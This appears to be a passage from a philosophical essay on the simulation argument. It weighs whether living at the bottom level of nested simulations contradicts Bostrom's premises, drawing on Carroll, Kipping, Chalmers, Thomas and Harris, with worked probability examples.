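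Any of these narrower classes changes the conundrum, because only the people at each level whose evidence resembles ours now matter, rather than the level's total population. The narrower classes exclude people in visibly crude worlds and members of civilizations that already run simulations. They still include people who live early in the history of such civilizations, because those people can't yet tell that their descendants will simulate anyone.

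In Kipping's example, suppose that one world in ten in generations 2 to 4 contains people with evidence like ours, but only one in a thousand in the last generation does, because most worlds there are too crude. Such people then live in 25,510 worlds in the earlier generations and 12,500 in the last. If each of these worlds contains equally many of them, the chance that we live in a last-generation world falls from 98% to about a third. If last-generation worlds are as likely as earlier ones to contain such people, the chance stays at 98%. Carroll's objection therefore needs a further premise, that last-generation simulations contain most of the people whose evidence resembles ours.

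This change has less effect on the inference that we live in a simulation at all. Even if only one simulated world in a thousand resembled ours, the example would contain more than 12,000 such worlds and only one base reality. Someone who adopts the narrower class could therefore deny that we probably live at the bottom level and still hold that we probably live in a simulation.

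## Whether living at the bottom contradicts the premise

Suppose that the chain of simulations has a bottom level and that we probably live there. Whether this contradicts the premise that simulating a civilization is easy depends on who is supposed to find it easy. The premise could mean any of three things:

- Some civilization, somewhere in reality, can simulate conscious people.
- A civilization in our own universe can do so.
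- Our civilization will in fact do so.

If we live at the bottom level, someone above us has simulated conscious people, so such simulations are possible somewhere, but nobody in our universe can ever make them. Carroll therefore has a contradiction only if the seven-step argument depends on a claim about simulations made in our own universe.

The argument as Carroll wrote it does include such a claim. In step 3 of *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation*, he says that there are probably many simulated civilizations "within the lifetime of our universe". At the bottom level there are none. Someone who gave a 98% probability to living at the bottom, as in Kipping's example, could therefore give step 3 at most 2%. Step 1 still holds, because people who can't simulate a civilization can imagine doing so. Step 2 also holds if "the universe" covers the simulators' world as well as ours.

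A defender could delete step 3 and still reach the conclusion. Steps 5 to 7 require only that most observers live in simulations, and step 4 already includes a higher civilization that runs many universes like ours. Simulations inside our universe probably don't contain us. In *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers considers the objection that someone who has just created a trillion simulated people knows he isn't one of them. Bostrom thinks the creator should doubt this if the simulated people are perfect copies of him who also seem to be creating a trillion others. Chalmers replies that this reasoning doesn't obviously apply when the simulated people differ from their creator, as many presumably would.

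Step 3 still matters as evidence. We have never seen a civilization above ours, and the main reason to think one could simulate us is that our descendants seem likely to be able to simulate people. If we live at the bottom, that forecast is wrong. Deleting step 3 therefore replaces Carroll's contradiction with the objection that the argument undermines its own evidence. Aaronson's complaint about sawing off the branch is an objection of this kind.

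### Civilizations that never simulate anyone

Long before Carroll's post, Bostrom noted in his 2003 paper that the computers in base reality would have to supply the computing power for every level of simulation, and that simulating even one posthuman civilization might take a prohibitive amount. If so, he wrote, we should expect our simulation to end when we are about to become posthuman.

In his FAQ, Bostrom adds that simulators could instead stop a simulated civilization from using too much computing power. Ending the simulation would not necessarily end the people in it. He accepts that most civilizations may therefore be "leaf nodes", his term for simulations that contain no further simulations. This is close to the result Carroll found contradictory, but Bostrom's argument allows it because his premise about computing power concerns civilizations in base reality.

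The formula P × I × N / (P × I × N + 1) shows why. Suppose base reality contains one civilization, which runs 10,000 simulated histories and stops each one before its people can run their own. If P, I and N describe civilizations in base reality, then P and I are both 1, N is 10,000, and the formula gives the correct fraction of people in simulations, 10,000 out of 10,001. If P described all 10,001 civilizations, it would be only 1/10,001, because no simulated civilization becomes posthuman, and the formula would wrongly give about 50%. P must therefore be the survival rate of unsimulated civilizations, which doesn't change even if every simulated civilization fails.

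Chalmers's broader version makes this explicit by referring to what *unsimulated* beings will create. It doesn't say that we can simulate anyone.

In *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, Harris uses the danger of a shutdown to argue for Bostrom's proposition 2, that mature civilizations almost never run ancestor simulations. A civilization that might itself live in a simulation has a selfish reason not to create one. The new simulation could overload a computer at a higher level, or lead the people at that level to shut everything down to prevent an overload. Its inhabitants could also cause an overload later by running simulations of their own. A civilization in base reality can't be sure that it lives there, so it has the same reason not to create simulations.

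This argument works only if almost every civilization is cautious, since even a very small share of willing ones could run enough simulations to make simulated people the majority. And if nearly every civilization held back out of fear, hardly anyone would live in a simulation and there would be little to fear. Harris credits the philosopher Preston Greene with the point that this makes the decision unstable.

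### Bostrom's answer to the charge of self-undermining

Bostrom answers the charge by considering two cases. If we live in a simulation, base reality permits simulations, and proposition 3 is true. If we don't, our evidence about physics and computing is evidence about base reality, and it suggests that a mature civilization could run vast numbers of simulations. The original reasoning then applies, so at least one of the three propositions is very probably true. Bostrom concludes that the three-way claim holds in either case.

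This answer can't save the seven-step argument, because it gives no independent support to the simulation hypothesis. The first case assumes that we live in a simulation and the second assumes that we don't, so reasoning within the second case can't lead to the conclusion that we probably live in a simulation.

The same problem leaves a gap in the defence of the three-way claim. Perhaps civilizations in base reality survive and run vast numbers of simulations, and we are among the few people who live outside them. We can dismiss this as improbable only by comparing ourselves with the many simulated people who have similar evidence, but they belong to the other case.

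Thomas (2024) makes this comparison in *Simulation Expectation*. He agrees that if we live in a simulation, we know little about base reality, which need not resemble our world. He therefore uses our evidence only under the assumption that we live in base reality, and asks how many simulated people like us we should then expect for each unsimulated one. He proves that the odds that we live in a simulation are at least as high as this expected ratio. The proof assumes that people with no other evidence should base their odds of being simulated on the ratio of simulated to unsimulated people, and that the rest of our evidence makes little difference.

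In his example, if we live in base reality, there is a 90% chance that nobody ever simulates people like us and a 10% chance that simulated people outnumber unsimulated ones by 100 to 1. The expected ratio is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.

The odds that we live in a simulation are at least ten to one. If the possibility that we are unsimulated people in a reality that contains such simulations has a weight of 1, the possibility that we live in base reality and there are no such simulations has a weight of 9, because it is nine times as likely. The possibility that we are simulated has a weight of 100, because simulated people are 100 times as numerous wherever such simulations exist. The total is 100 for living in a simulation and 10 against.

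With this approach, the argument needs only the conditional claim that if we live in base reality, there is a reasonable chance that our descendants will simulate many people like us. It no longer needs the claim that people in our universe can simulate anyone. The conditional claim is consistent with our living at the bottom, where nobody can run such simulations. Similarly, I can believe that a banknote would buy dinner if it were genuine, and also that it is probably forged.

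Thomas's argument depends on which of our evidence we set aside. He compares us with people on "minor variants of 21st century Earth", and assumes that our other evidence has little bearing on whether we are simulated. But according to astronomy, the universe is more than 10 billion years old and mostly lifeless. Few simulated worlds would really be like that, since faking the appearance takes less computing power. Knowing that our universe is vast and old would therefore give us strong evidence that we live in base reality. Simulated people would share our evidence, though, if all we know is that the universe looks that way. Thomas favors relying only on the appearance here, though he admits that he has no compelling argument for doing so.

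The argument would also fail if we discovered that nobody in our universe could ever simulate a person, because the expected ratio, supposing we live in base reality, would then be zero. People at the bottom who discovered their own limits would therefore lose the main argument for believing they were simulated, even though they were. Bostrom told Carroll that if we live in a simulation, progress in neuroscience and hardware should tend not to show that simulations are infeasible, though he allowed that our physics might differ from the simulators'. For people at the bottom, this prediction would hold only if they never discovered their limits.

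### Simulators with unknown physics

One reply is that simulators whose world has unknown physics are effectively supernatural beings, no more credible than a god or a deceiving demon. On this view, if the simulators share our physics instead, their computing power runs out and Carroll's contradiction returns.

Bostrom replies that simulators would be natural beings, subject to the laws of their own world. They would not be strictly all-knowing or all-powerful, and might well be finite. He told Carroll that they could act "more or less like gods" towards us, so the comparison has some basis. But Thomas's argument gives a reason to take simulators seriously that doesn't apply to demons, because it starts from what our descendants might build if we live in base reality.

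There would also be no contradiction if base reality had the same physics as our world. A simulated world can follow the same laws as base reality, as far as its inhabitants can tell, with far less computing power available to it. Its scientists could calculate that enormous computers were possible, but the simulators could still prevent anyone from building them.

### What people at the bottom would see

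We have general-purpose computers and increasingly detailed simulations, and we see no clear errors in the world around us. These observations count against our living at the bottom only if people there would be less likely to make them than people elsewhere.

Kipping thinks that people at the bottom could share our belief that simulating people is possible. They could make very detailed simulations without conscious people in them, and so arrive at Bostrom's three propositions as we do. He says that this partly resolves Carroll's contradiction. It explains why people at the bottom would accept the premise, and it means that our own acceptance of it is no evidence that we live higher up. They would be mistaken only if they expected to simulate conscious people themselves, since somebody at a higher level can.

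However, this description fits us only if simulating a conscious mind takes more computing power than Bostrom supposes. The fastest supercomputers perform more than 10¹⁸ operations a second, and his highest estimate for a brain is 10¹⁷. By that estimate, we already have enough computing power for a conscious mind and lack only the program. That would be evidence against our living at a level where nobody can simulate even one person. We could still live at a level where nobody can simulate a civilization, since even Bostrom's lower figure for human history, 10³³ operations, would take such a machine about 30 million years.

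In a comment under *Maybe We Do Not Live in a Simulation*, Torek suggests briefer simulations, which would fit what we see without any assumption about how much computing power a mind needs. Until somebody switched such a world off, its progress would look like ours. So our progress so far is no evidence against living in one, though it would become evidence if we passed the point where we would expect simulators to switch it off. On this account, people at the bottom might be able to simulate a civilization if they had more time.

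*The View From Ground Level* describes a much stranger bottom level. Alexander, who warns readers to treat his arguments of this type as trolling, reasons that a world unable to simulate others could not contain general-purpose computers, because anyone with enough time and resources could expand one into a full simulation. The inhabitants' brains would have to run in the world above, and a scientist who dissected an inhabitant's head might find a featureless crystal that somehow sent out nerve impulses. If the bottom level had to be like this, our computers and our neuroscience would be very strong evidence that we don't live there.

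Torek objected in a comment under Alexander's post that Carroll's argument is about finite resources. The bottom level can be full of ordinary computers that lack the memory and time to simulate a civilization, so our having computers is little evidence of whether we live there.

Alexander also imagines a bottom level where people can build any computer they like, but where the simulators have left out the physics that explains consciousness. Our difficulty in explaining consciousness would then be evidence that we live at the bottom. This conflicts with Bostrom's assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness, because under that assumption any computer with enough resources could produce it. People in base reality might find consciousness just as puzzling, in which case our puzzlement would be no evidence of which level we live on.

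Glitches in the simulation could be better evidence. Harris argues that they should become more common with depth, because glitches at one level can cause glitches at the next and because nesting strains the computers in base reality. But there may be many more worlds at deeper levels, so most glitch-free worlds could still be deep ones.

In Kipping's example, the bottom level's share of glitch-free worlds depends heavily on how quickly such worlds become rarer from one level to the next. Suppose that a tenth of the worlds at level 1 are free of noticeable glitches, a hundredth at level 2, and so on. The number of glitch-free worlds still grows from 10 at level 1 to 1,250 at level 4, the bottom. That level contains about 98% of all worlds and about 80% of the glitch-free ones. If the glitch-free fraction instead falls by a factor of 100 at each level, the bottom has only about 4% of the expected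 number of glitch-free worlds. Harris doubts that we can estimate these rates reliably.

The simulators might also hide the glitches. Bostrom points out that our brains usually keep us from noticing we are dreaming, even though dreams are full of anomalies. An advanced civilization should be able to hide anomalies at least as well, so the absence of visible glitches is weak evidence about our level.

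### If we ran simulations ourselves

If we simulated conscious people, we would know that we didn't live at the bottom or in any other simulation that contains no simulations. We might still live in a simulation higher up. Kipping concludes that success would make this very probable, because it would rule out the hypothesis that nobody ever runs such simulations. Thomas argues that success could instead be evidence that we live in base reality, since most simulated worlds probably contain no simulations.

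Both effects appear in an example Thomas gives, in which base reality runs 100 worlds and each of those runs 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,100 are simulated, but only base reality and the 100 worlds at level 1 run simulations. If we already knew this hierarchy existed, success would reduce the odds that we live in a simulation from 10,100:1 to 100:1. If we had begun by giving equal odds to this hierarchy and to there being no simulations, success would raise the probability that we live in a simulation from just under 50% to about 99%.

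These figures assume that simulators allow nesting. Harris thinks they would have good reason to prevent it, and if they always prevented it, we could prove that we live in base reality by successfully running a simulation.
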